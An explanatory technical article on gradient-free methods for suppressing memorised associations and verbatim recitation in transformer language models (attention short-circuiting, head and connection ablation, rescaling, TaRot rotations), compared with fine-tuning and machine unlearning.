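# Gradient-free editing of language models to suppress memorised associations, compared with fine-tuning

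## Memorised associations and what counts as gradient-free editing

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it on a large body of documents by adjusting billions of numbers, the weights, until the continuations found in those documents become probable. The weights come to encode grammar and general patterns, as well as memorised associations, in which a context makes a certain word or longer continuation likely because the two appeared together in particular training texts. Many of these associations are useful, but others lead to wrong answers, preserve outdated facts, or cause the model to recite private or copyrighted passages word for word.

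The usual remedy is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's predictions. Researchers have also built methods that suppress an association, making its output less likely, without updating anything by gradient descent. Some of these gradient-free methods switch off or rotate signals inside the network, some correct those signals while the model generates text, and some calculate a change of weights from a formula. They are attractive because they need less computing time than fine-tuning and sometimes fewer examples.

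### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

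Two sorts of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several heads that work in parallel. At the current position $i$, a head gives each token $j$ up to that point a weight $a_{ij}$, with the weights summing to one, averages the vectors $x_j$ accordingly, and multiplies the result by a matrix of its own:

$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}.$$

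The attention output is the sum over all heads, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. The other kind of layer, the feed-forward or MLP layer, consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron compares the residual vector with a pattern in its input weights and produces one number, its activation $n_u$. The layer then adds $\sum_u n_u w_u$ to the stream, where $w_u$ is the neuron's fixed output vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this as a memory lookup in which the input pattern is the key and the output vector is the value that the neuron contributes when the key matches.

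After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Since every layer contributes by addition, the logits break up into a sum, leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector:

$$\text{logits}=\Big(x_{\text{token}}+\sum \text{attention outputs}+\sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)W_U.$$

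One can therefore calculate how much a head or neuron raised a token's score, and so look for the part responsible for an unwanted word. But the sum captures only direct effects. Later layers take the output of earlier ones as input, so deleting a head also changes the terms of the layers after it.

### Superposition

The main obstacle to suppressing a memorised association is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If each association had its own head or neuron, suppressing it would only require finding that component and turning it off.

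*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a network stores two features in a single number. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores $h=f_1-f_2$, which is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both occur together, because $h$ is then zero and both look absent. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, or one case in 400 at $p=0.05$. At that value, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance, while a purely linear decoder recovers at most half, whatever the value of $p$.

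Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a more visual example in which red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any colour mixed from at most two of them has its own point. Once all three may be active, different colours can share a point, as a dark red and a medium salmon do.

The same picture shows how an edit can have unintended effects. To eliminate red, someone might delete the whole direction along which red lies. Green points partly in the opposite direction, so it loses that component, and a reading of pure green along green's own arrow drops from 1 to 3/4. Blue's reading drops by the same amount.

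In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements through training. Given five features and two dimensions, their network represented only the two most important features when all were frequently active, but arranged all five as a pentagon when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. The evidence for attention heads in full-sized models is less direct. In *Data-scarce Behavior Editing of Language Models*, Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2025) reason that web text contains vastly more token associations than any model has heads, so each head must hold many associations and nobody can switch off just one of them. They present this counting argument as a hypothesis, and it is their reason for rotating attention outputs instead of deleting them in their method, TaRot.

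### Three kinds of memorised association

Papers on the subject use "memorised" for at least three different things, and a method that works on one need not work on another.

A spurious token link is a connection between tokens that is irrelevant to the task or works against it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found clear examples in the weights of one-layer models. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot represent the three-way dependence between the words. Such links are harder to demonstrate in large models. Singh and colleagues cite erratic performance on prompts with a few examples, invented facts and harmful output as signs of them, though each has other possible causes. The practical test is an indirect one, which is to suppress something in the model and see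 whether task scores rise.

A stored fact, by contrast, has no fixed wording. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, use the British prime minister as an example. If an edit changes the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" to Boris Johnson, it should also change the answers to paraphrases, to "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", and to the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May is the PM. They define the edit's scope as the set of inputs whose answers should change. Answers to all other inputs should stay the same, even if the questions look similar. Testing an edited fact therefore requires questions both inside and outside the scope, and where the scope ends is partly a matter of judgement.

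Memorisation of a verbatim passage can be defined strictly because the exact wording matters. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use the standard notion of (n,k)-memorisation. A sequence of $n$ tokens from the training data is (n,k)-memorised if the model, given the first $k$ tokens, produces the remaining $n-k$ exactly under greedy decoding, which chooses the single most probable token at each step. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", which is ten tokens long, and the words before the number take up the first five. The sentence is (10,5)-memorised if the model, given only those words, produces the number with every digit correct.

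The test's strictness makes it easy to run, but a pass or a fail can mislead. The result depends on $k$, since longer prompts tend to draw out more memorised text, as *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports. Greedy decoding also misses passages that the model often produces when sampled. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that Llama 1 13B fails to reproduce greedily but produces about one time in seven when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. An edit that only moved the correct token from first place to second would therefore pass the (n,k) test, but the model could still produce the passage when sampled.

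Tests for memorisation can also give false positives, because a capable model can complete a text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages inside and outside the training data of OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. When the model had to fill in only the last ten tokens, it reproduced unseen endings about 24 per cent as often as seen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recitations were ordinary prediction. An edit can therefore score well on a test of short exact matches by making the model worse at predicting text.

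### Perplexity and F1

Researchers check for that kind of damage mostly with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

or the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and a rise after an edit means that general prediction has suffered. As an average over thousands of tokens, perplexity can stay almost level while a particular fact or skill disappears.

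F1 measures classification performance as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is the share of items given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of items in the class that are given the label. Suppose a model labels ten news stories as sport, eight of them correctly, and the collection contains sixteen sports stories. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62. With several classes, researchers usually average F1 across them. F1 is informative when a model favours one answer regardless of the input, because plain accuracy can still be high if that answer is common.

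### Fine-tuning and the alternatives

Fine-tuning starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted tokens low probability. The gradient of the loss states, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, then computes a new gradient and repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. Some variants train only a small set of added weights. To make a model forget, developers can reverse the sign. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, give the common form, which descends on a retain set (examples on which behaviour should stay the same) and ascends on a forget set (examples whose reproduction should stop):

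$$\theta'=\theta-\eta_r\nabla L_{\text{retain}}+\eta_f\nabla L_{\text{forget}}.$$

The two terms pull against each other. Too large an $\eta_f$ wrecks the model, and too small a one leaves the passage in place.

The alternatives differ in how much they rely on gradients, and some use none. An experimenter can set an attention head's output to zero and observe the effect. Output Vector Editing (OVE) calculates new output vectors for a few MLP neurons by least squares, which has an exact solution. TaRot finds its rotation angles by Bayesian optimisation. It scores each setting on 6 to 20 labelled examples and uses a statistical model of the earlier trials to choose the next one. TaRot therefore still needs optimisation and labelled examples, but not derivatives.

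Other methods compute gradients to measure the model rather than to train it. Gated Subspace Steering (GSS), the method of Zhang and colleagues, collects gradients once over a set of training sequences, uses them to find the directions in which to correct the model's internal vectors, and needs no gradients after that. The K-FAC edit also gathers statistics, which it uses to find and remove the weight components that least affect the loss on ordinary text. Both methods count as gradient-free in the sense that they don't use gradient descent, although both require backpropagation through the model.

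The label "gradient-free" is a poor guide to whether a method uses gradient-based training. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to SERAC, which stores corrections in an external memory and leaves the original model unchanged. But SERAC also relies on two auxiliary networks trained by ordinary supervised learning, one to decide whether a stored correction applies and one to answer if it does. Here "gradient-free" means that SERAC does not derive an edit from the gradients of the model being edited.

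SERAC also shows that whether a method uses gradients is separate from whether it changes the model's weights. A run-time change acts during generation and leaves the weights as they were, whereas a weight change stays in the model.

| Method | Use of gradients | Place of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off heads or layers | None | Run time, or zeros in the weights |
| TaRot | None; search by trial | Fixed rotation of attention outputs |
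| OVE | None in the least-squares step | Weights |
| GSS | Collected once | Run time |
| K-FAC edit | Collected once | Weights |
| SERAC | Training of two helper networks | Outside the model |
| Fine-tuning | At every step | Weights, original or added |

TaRot falls between the two. Its rotation is the same for every input, so an engineer could multiply it into the neighbouring weight matrix and ship an edited model with no run-time step. GSS cannot be merged this way because it applies its correction only where a measured value crosses a threshold, which no fixed matrix can reproduce. This matters because anyone who holds the files of a model protected only at run time can leave the protection out.

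### Suppression and removal

A weight change may only hide an association, as a run-time change does. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing the effect of targeted training data on a model from suppressing targeted content in its output. Removal is judged against a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define approximate removal as a bound on the distance between the edited model and such a retrained one, measured in either weights or behaviour, and want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this. A weight change that stops a sentence from appearing has not been shown to meet that standard until someone compares the edited model with a retrained one.

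Removal does not guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like Spiderman. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers about the deleted material, so the lowest possible score on the forget set is not necessarily the right target. Shankar and colleagues add a middle level, at which the internal traces are weaker but still present, and conclude that none of the families of methods they review achieves true forgetting.

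How much of this applies depends on the kind of association. For a verbatim passage, one can in principle list the documents that contain it, so removal is well defined even where retraining is too expensive to try. A well-known fact is scattered over thousands of documents, many of which only imply it. A spurious link between tokens may come from the statistics of the whole corpus, with no identifiable forget set, and suppression is then the only goal one can state precisely.

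The methods' requirements differ in the same way. TaRot requires a handful of labelled examples and a score, and the evidence for it is better performance on a task. GSS requires training sequences, a second model for comparison and one round of gradients, and the evidence for it is less recitation. The amounts of data they need are not directly comparable, because TaRot uses labelled news stories and GSS uses passages that the model should stop reciting.

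## Switching off attention layers and heads

The simplest gradient-free way to suppress a memorised association is to disable the part of the network that carries it. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) disabled whole attention layers, one at a time in most experiments, to see whether a model could stop reciting memorised text verbatim but keep its general abilities.

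### Attention short-circuiting

In every head of the chosen layer, Menta and colleagues replace the attention weights with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each position then gives itself a weight of one and all earlier tokens a weight of zero, so the sum in the formula for a head shrinks to a single term:

$$\text{head}(i)=x_i W_{OV}.$$

The layer still adds a vector to the residual stream, but the vector contains no information from other positions. The MLP layers, the normalisation steps and all the weights are unchanged. Menta and colleagues call this intervention short-circuiting.

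Setting the layer's whole output to zero would be simpler, but they report that it makes the model produce gibberish. The later layers were trained on sums that included this attention output, so removing it gives them vectors unlike any in training. Short-circuiting supplies a substitute that is more like those training inputs. The substitute isn't perfect, since a head that normally averages over many tokens now passes on one token's vector at full strength.

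Menta and colleagues also derive two bounds on how far the edit can move the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Let $v$ be the layer's normal output at the last position and $v_{IA}$ the output after short-circuiting. Let $\alpha$ be the attention weight that the last token normally gives itself, and $M$ the largest distance between its vector and that of any earlier token. With a matrix $W$ as a linear approximation of the MLP layer, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_{IA}$ as the errors of that approximation, the first bound is

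$$\lVert v_{IA}-v\rVert \le (1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\lVert \epsilon_{IA}-\epsilon\rVert .$$

The edit therefore changes little if the last token already attends mostly to itself, or if the earlier tokens have similar vectors. The second bound limits how much the change can grow in the next layer. Ignoring approximation errors, it grows by a factor of at most $(1+\lVert W\rVert)(1+\alpha)$. With $\lVert W\rVert=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.2$, that factor is 1.8, and over ten such layers the bound increases about 350-fold. A change near the input can grow more than one near the output because it passes through more layers.

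The bounds don't justify Menta and colleagues' inference that memorisation stems mainly from attention in the deeper layers. An upper bound only limits how large a change can be, and the real change may be far smaller. $M$ and $\lVert W\rVert$ also differ between layers, so an early layer may not even have the higher bound. Above all, neither bound contains a term for memorised text, so both would hold for a model that had memorised nothing. The bounds may explain why early edits do more general damage, but evidence that memorisation depends mainly on the deeper layers has to come from the experiments.

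### What happens at different depths

Menta and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Both families were trained on the Pile, a public corpus. For each family, the researchers collected 15,000 training passages, and the models could reproduce more than 90 per cent of them. To reproduce a passage, a GPT-Neo model had to continue a 150-token prompt with the correct 50 tokens, and a Pythia model a 32-token prompt with the correct 32.

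They measured recitation in three ways. Exact match is the same as the (n,k) test. Token accuracy is the share of the continuation's tokens that are right. Completion entropy adds up the uncertainty of the model's predictions over the continuation, and is much lower for memorised passages than for others. They measured general ability with ARC-Easy (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a story), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a long passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

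In GPT-Neo 1.3B, short-circuiting a single layer in the last quarter of the network (layers 18 to 24) cut recitation substantially and hardly affected the benchmarks. Perplexity rose only slightly, the text stayed coherent, and some edited models even beat the original on LAMBADA. Short-circuiting an early layer almost eliminated recitation, but benchmark accuracy fell to the level of guessing and the text became incoherent. Multiple-choice scores can be high despite severe damage. With the first layer short-circuited, the model sometimes scored well on a benchmark although it couldn't write a coherent sentence.

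The late-layer effect held in all six models but was weaker in larger ones, and short-circuiting a single layer reduced recitation less in the larger Pythia models. In an appendix, Menta and colleagues therefore short-circuited a quarter of the layers at once. Exact match fell to nearly zero in every model, whichever quarter they chose, and short-circuiting the last quarter reduced benchmark performance the least.

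The appendix result complicates the claim that memory lies deep in the network. If disabling any quarter stops recitation, exact match doesn't distinguish between the quarters, and only the harm to everything else varies with depth. The result is still useful for suppressing recitation, since disabling the last quarter does the least harm. It is weaker evidence about where memories are stored, because a model that writes gibberish can't recite anything.

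Exact match also exaggerates the effect of small disturbances. If an edit left each of 50 tokens correct with an independent probability of 95 per cent, the model would reproduce the full passage only about 8 per cent of the time. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that between 10 and 20 per cent of the sequences they drew from a published list of Pythia's memorised text failed the test on their own machines, probably because of tiny numerical differences. Token accuracy is less sensitive to small changes, and Menta and colleagues report that it too fell sharply when they short-circuited late layers. But they tested only greedy decoding and leave stronger extraction attempts to future work.

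Performance also fell less on PIQA and ARC-Easy than on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, and many layers could be short-circuited with almost no loss on the first two. Menta and colleagues conclude that these layers contribute almost exclusively to memorisation and not to reasoning. A simpler explanation is that short questions rely less on attention, whereas LAMBADA requires information from a long passage, which short-circuiting cuts off.

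### Cutting single connections

Short-circuiting a layer disables all its heads for every input. A finer approach is to ablate, or switch off, only selected components. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, found that replacing a component's output with zeros disrupted the computation in Llama-2 7B, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation over a set of other inputs. They could then switch off about 600 of the model's 1,024 heads and keep over 90 per cent of its accuracy on a reasoning task.

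In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) prefer the mean to zero because a component may almost never output zero in normal operation, so a zero can act as a strong and misleading signal to later layers. The mean is the best general guess at the withheld value.

Their own method cuts even finer than single heads. They describe GPT-2 Small as a graph of 158 nodes (the input, the output, and every head and MLP layer) joined by 11,611 connections. Cutting a connection stops one later component from receiving a head's output, while all the others still receive it. To choose the cuts, they give each connection a number $w$ between 0 and 1 and pass on

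$$w\,v+(1-w)\,\mu,$$

where $v$ is the true output and $\mu$ is its replacement, either zero or the mean. They then train these numbers to raise the loss on toxic forum posts, keep it low on 10,000 samples of web text, and cut as few connections as possible. Finally they round each number to 0 or 1. Because of this training the method is not gradient-free in the sense used here, although it leaves the model's weights alone.

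The table gives the results on held-out text. Toxicity is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for the model's continuations of the prompts that had produced the worst output. The loss columns show the model's loss on ordinary web text, first by itself and then right after a toxic passage.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Toxicity | Loss on web text | Loss after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
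| 12 connections set to zero | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections set to their mean | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on the same two goals | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the toxic output but badly damaged the model's ability to continue normal text after a toxic passage. Loss on that text rose from 4.6 to 7.4, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 100 to more than 1,600. The ablations did almost no such damage but left around half of the toxicity in place. Because toxicity is a broad tendency rather than a particular memorised passage, these figures don't show how well the method would suppress a single sentence. Zeroing parts of a model is not always destructive, though. GPT-2 still worked with twelve connections zeroed, whereas Menta and colleagues' models broke down when a whole layer's output was zeroed.

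### Rescaling heads

A head can also be rescaled instead of switched off, by multiplying its output by a factor between 0 and 1. Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024) compare their rotations with rescaling in *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models*, an earlier paper on TaRot, and find the factors with the same trial-and-error search. Rescaling needs only one number per head and no gradients.

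Rescaling is imprecise because a single factor applies to the head's entire output. In the earlier example, the head promotes "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and the mistaken "keep … in bay". Halving its output halves its direct contribution to the scores of all three phrases. Any factor above zero preserves the head's ranking of the tokens it promotes, and a factor of zero removes its direct contribution to all of them. Rescaling therefore helps only if the head's other associations don't matter for the task. Singh and colleagues found it erratic across models and tasks, which they attribute to superposition.

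Cutting individual connections avoids part of this problem because a head can keep its influence on some later components and lose it on others. This method still can't separate two associations that depend on the same connection.

When an experimenter switches off one component of a large model, other components take over its function, which Dutta and colleagues describe as the "hydra effect". Switching off a head may therefore change nothing even if that head normally matters, and a memorised output may survive the loss of the head that usually produces it.

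### Which layers hold memorised text

Menta and colleagues' results point to the last layers, but earlier work had pointed to the first. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) singled out one head in layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M as important for reciting paragraphs. This head's attention correlated more strongly with rare tokens than any other head's. The researchers suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

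In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue that the two groups studied different passages. They trained image classifiers on maps of the attention weights in Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, and tested which ways of sorting recited passages the classifiers could learn. The best scheme separated passages that the model recalls from those it guesses because repetition or a template makes much of the ending predictable. When text the model had not memorised was included as a third class, the lowest F1 for any class was 89 per cent.

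In the 12-billion-parameter model, guessed passages stood out by their attention in the lower layers, especially layer 6, unmemorised text in the middle layers, and recalled passages in the last layers, where tokens attended mainly to the few tokens just before them. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54 per cent of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were computer code, whose strict syntax makes endings easier to guess. The attention patterns suggest that short-circuiting the last layers works because it cuts the short-range links needed for recall and spares the middle layers that ordinary text relies on. This evidence is indirect, since a pattern that helps a classifier may not cause the recitation, and Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention.

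Eichin and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. They traced how each part of the network contributed to learning 64 memorised sequences during training. The contributions were spread throughout the model but peaked in the lower layers and in the MLPs, even though the Pythia samples had been filtered to remove code and repetitive sequences. This filter should have excluded many of the guessable passages, but some may have remained because Dentan and colleagues define guessing more broadly than the filter does. Setting the most influential internal weights to zero, a share of only 0.00002 in the 1-billion-parameter model, stopped the recitation and raised the loss on other text only modestly. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on one attention head was enough. Unlike Dentan and colleagues, Eichin and colleagues changed the model itself, but they tested the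 edit on the same sequences they had used to choose the weights.

The methods differ as much as the samples. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that vary between ablation studies, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions. Menta and colleagues replaced attention patterns, while Eichin and colleagues zeroed individual weights.

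Both results can be right if a recitation needs several parts of the network in turn. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that the components that start a recitation can also continue it, but those that only continue it can't start one. A break at either stage would make the model fail an exact-match test. Successful ablation shows that a component is necessary for the recitation, but not that the text is stored there.

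TaRot rotates attention outputs only in the first half of the network. To support this choice, Singh and colleagues cite Dutta and colleagues for the claim that associations from pretraining mostly reside there. Dutta and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures, such as "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus." They applied the unembedding to each head's output to find the highest-scoring token, and checked whether this token followed the current one anywhere in the prompt. Since the creatures are fictional, the model could have learned such pairs only from the prompt. Heads whose top token completed such a pair appeared mostly after layer 16 of 32.

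This shows where the model begins to follow its prompt. It is an inference that associations from training dominate the earlier layers, because a head that doesn't follow the prompt may be doing something else, such as preparing information for later layers. Dutta and colleagues also used invented creatures to keep memorised facts out of the experiment, and they did not test recitation. Their finding concerns links between pairs of tokens, so it doesn't conflict with Menta and colleagues' results on passages of 32 or 50 tokens. Those results don't refute TaRot's choice, but they do reveal a risk in it, since replacing the attention pattern did the most harm in the early layers.

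## Rotating attention outputs

TaRot rotates each attention head's output vector by fixed angles before the model adds it to the residual stream, leaving every head switched on. The rotation is meant to make the head promote a better token while keeping its other associations. How well this can work depends on how a head comes to link tokens.

### How a head learns token links

The simplest case is a model with a single attention head and no MLP layers. Represent each token $t_i$ as a column of zeros with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The head averages these columns with its attention weights, which gives a context vector $c=\sum_i a_i t_i$. Everything the head does next is multiplication by fixed matrices, so one matrix $M$ describes the whole route from attended tokens to next-token scores:

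$$\text{logits}=D\,t_n+M\,c.$$

$M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "York" and column "New" is how much full attention to "New" adds to the score of "York". The term $D\,t_n$ is the direct effect of the current token $t_n$ on the prediction, which travels through the residual stream and bypasses the head.

The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Let $p$ be the column of predicted probabilities and $y$ the column for the true token. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is $p-y$, and because $M$ multiplies $c$, the derivative with respect to $M$ is $(p-y)c^\top$. One step of gradient descent is therefore

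$$M\leftarrow M+\eta\,(y-p)\,c^\top.$$

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "visited", "New", "York" and "pizza", and all scores start at zero, so each token has a probability of 0.25. In the training text "York" follows "New", and the head attends only to "New". Then $y-p$ is 0.75 for "York" and −0.25 for each of the others. The step changes only the column for "New", where it adds $0.75\eta$ to the entry for "York" and subtracts $0.25\eta$ from the other three.

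The same rule creates spurious links. If the text is "visited New York" and the head gives "New" a weight of 0.6 and "visited" a weight of 0.4, "York" gains $0.45\eta$ in the column for "New" and $0.3\eta$ in the column for "visited". Attention to "visited" then makes "York" more likely, regardless of which place was visited, until other training texts correct the entry.

Singh and colleagues use this derivation to argue that heads memorise token links, but two of their printed equations contain mistakes. One leaves the attention weights out of the sum over tokens. The other applies the softmax to the true next token instead of the model's predicted scores. Taken literally, this second equation would add about $0.52\eta$ to "York" at every repetition, even after the model had learned to predict "York" with certainty. In the correct version, the steps shrink as $p$ approaches $y$. Their conclusion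 still holds, because the correct step also stores the link.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) derives the combined effect of such steps over a whole corpus. The average update for a pair of tokens is proportional to the difference between how often the second follows the first and the model's predicted probability that it will. If "York" follows "New" three times out of four, its score stops rising once the model gives it a probability of 0.75.

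They also explain how a much smaller matrix can hold such a table. Real models represent tokens as vectors with far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. If token $i$ has the input vector $u_i$ and token $j$ the output vector $v_j$, training builds up a matrix of the form

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top .$$

When the vectors for different tokens are nearly perpendicular, $v_j^\top W u_i$ is close to $\alpha_{ij}$, the strength of the link from $i$ to $j$. They aren't exactly equal because the vectors overlap slightly, so other links also contribute to $v_j^\top W u_i$.

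A full table of token pairs for Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, would have about 16 billion entries. One head has only about a million weights on this route and passes everything through a vector of 128 numbers, so it can't set each entry separately. This is a stronger reason to expect superposition inside a head than the small number of heads.

### What changes in a deep model

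Beyond the first layer, a head receives residual vectors that mix information from many tokens, so the columns of $M$ no longer stand for single tokens. Its output passes through further heads, MLP layers and normalisation steps, so the rows no longer stand for the scores of single tokens either. The error $y-p$ also depends on the whole model, so a head's steps become small once other components predict "York" well, and the link may be spread over many components.

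Singh and colleagues accept that nobody can extract an exact table of token links from a deep model. They assume instead that each head memorises which direction to add to the residual stream when it receives a given sequence of residual vectors. This assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the one-layer derivation.

The "New York" example also exaggerates the role of attention. Because "New" comes immediately before "York", the direct route $D$ receives the same kind of update and could learn the link without any head. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives which weights learn first in an attention-only model. After $s$ small steps, the output matrix has grown in proportion to $s\eta$ and stores which token directly follows which. The matrices inside the heads that carry information from attended tokens grow roughly in proportion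 to $(s\eta)^2$, which is much smaller at first. They store a mixture of direct succession and longer-range co-occurrence. For example, in a corpus of children's stories, "fish" tends to come after "pond" and "lake". Such links are usually helpful, but the learning rule does not separate them from spurious ones.

The theory describes early training best. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on the children's stories, and after 100 passes through the data its weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the predicted weights. In Pythia-1.4B, which also has MLP layers, the match was close at first but gradually weakened, starting in the earlier layers. TaRot edits the first half of the network, so the theory's simple account of token links may be least accurate in the layers where TaRot relies on it most.

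Some memorised associations may not be stored in attention. Bietti and colleagues studied a small model in which they expected the feed-forward layer to learn token pairs common to all texts, and attention to handle pairs specific to the current text. If large models divide the work similarly, rotating attention outputs leaves many memorised pairs unchanged in the feed-forward layers. Eichin and colleagues found that feed-forward layers contributed most to memorised sequences, which supports this possibility.

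### The TaRot operator

The matrix $W_{OV}$ in the earlier formula for a head is the product of two smaller ones. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses each token's vector, from 4,096 numbers to 128 in Llama-3-8B, and the output projection $W_O$ expands the averaged result again. A layer with $H$ heads places their compressed outputs $h_1,\dots,h_H$ end to end in one vector of $d$ numbers and multiplies it by $W_O$. TaRot inserts a rotation between these two operations:

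$$\text{attention output}=W_O\,R_\Theta\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\ \vdots\\ h_H\end{pmatrix}.$$

$R_\Theta$ pairs the first number with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and rotates each pair by its own angle. As a matrix it has $2\times2$ blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$R_\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}B(\theta_1)& &\\ &\ddots&\\ & &B(\theta_{d/2})\end{pmatrix},\qquad B(\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

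Both numbers in each pair come from the same head, so the rotation never mixes heads. Each head outputs 128 numbers and so has 64 angles, which gives $d/2$, or 2,048, per layer. Rotating half of the model's $L$ layers takes $dL/4$ angles, or 32,768 for Llama-3-8B. Rescaling would need only 32 factors per layer. The Bayesian search sets them separately for each task.

### One rotation for every context

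A two-dimensional example shows how rotating a head's output can change which token it favours. Suppose that in some context the head produces $h=(1,0)$. In the space before $W_O$ is applied, the unwanted token's score rises along the direction $(1,0)$ and the wanted token's along $(0.6,0.8)$. (These directions are rows of $W_U W_O$ if $W_U$ has a row for each token.) The head's direct contribution to each score is the dot product of $h$ with that token's direction, so it adds 1 to the unwanted token's score and 0.6 to the wanted token's. Rotating $h$ by about 53 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 0.6, turns it into $(0.6,0.8)$ and swaps the two contributions. Rescaling $h$ by a positive factor can't do this because it preserves their ranking.

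Now suppose that the same head produces $(0,1)$ in an unrelated context. The rotation turns this vector into $(-0.8,0.6)$.

| Head output | Unwanted token before | Unwanted token after | Wanted token before | Wanted token after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second context, the head already favoured the right token, and the rotation removes that support. TaRot applies the same matrix to every input, so it can't correct the first context without changing the second when both use the same pair of numbers.

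The best angle also depends on the goal. At 53 degrees the wanted token has its highest possible score, but it leads the unwanted token by only 0.4. The lead is largest, at about 0.89, at 117 degrees, but the wanted token then scores only 0.45. On classification tasks, TaRot's search maximises the probability of the correct label, which depends on that label's lead over the others. The search can therefore select an angle that mainly lowers the scores of wrong answers.

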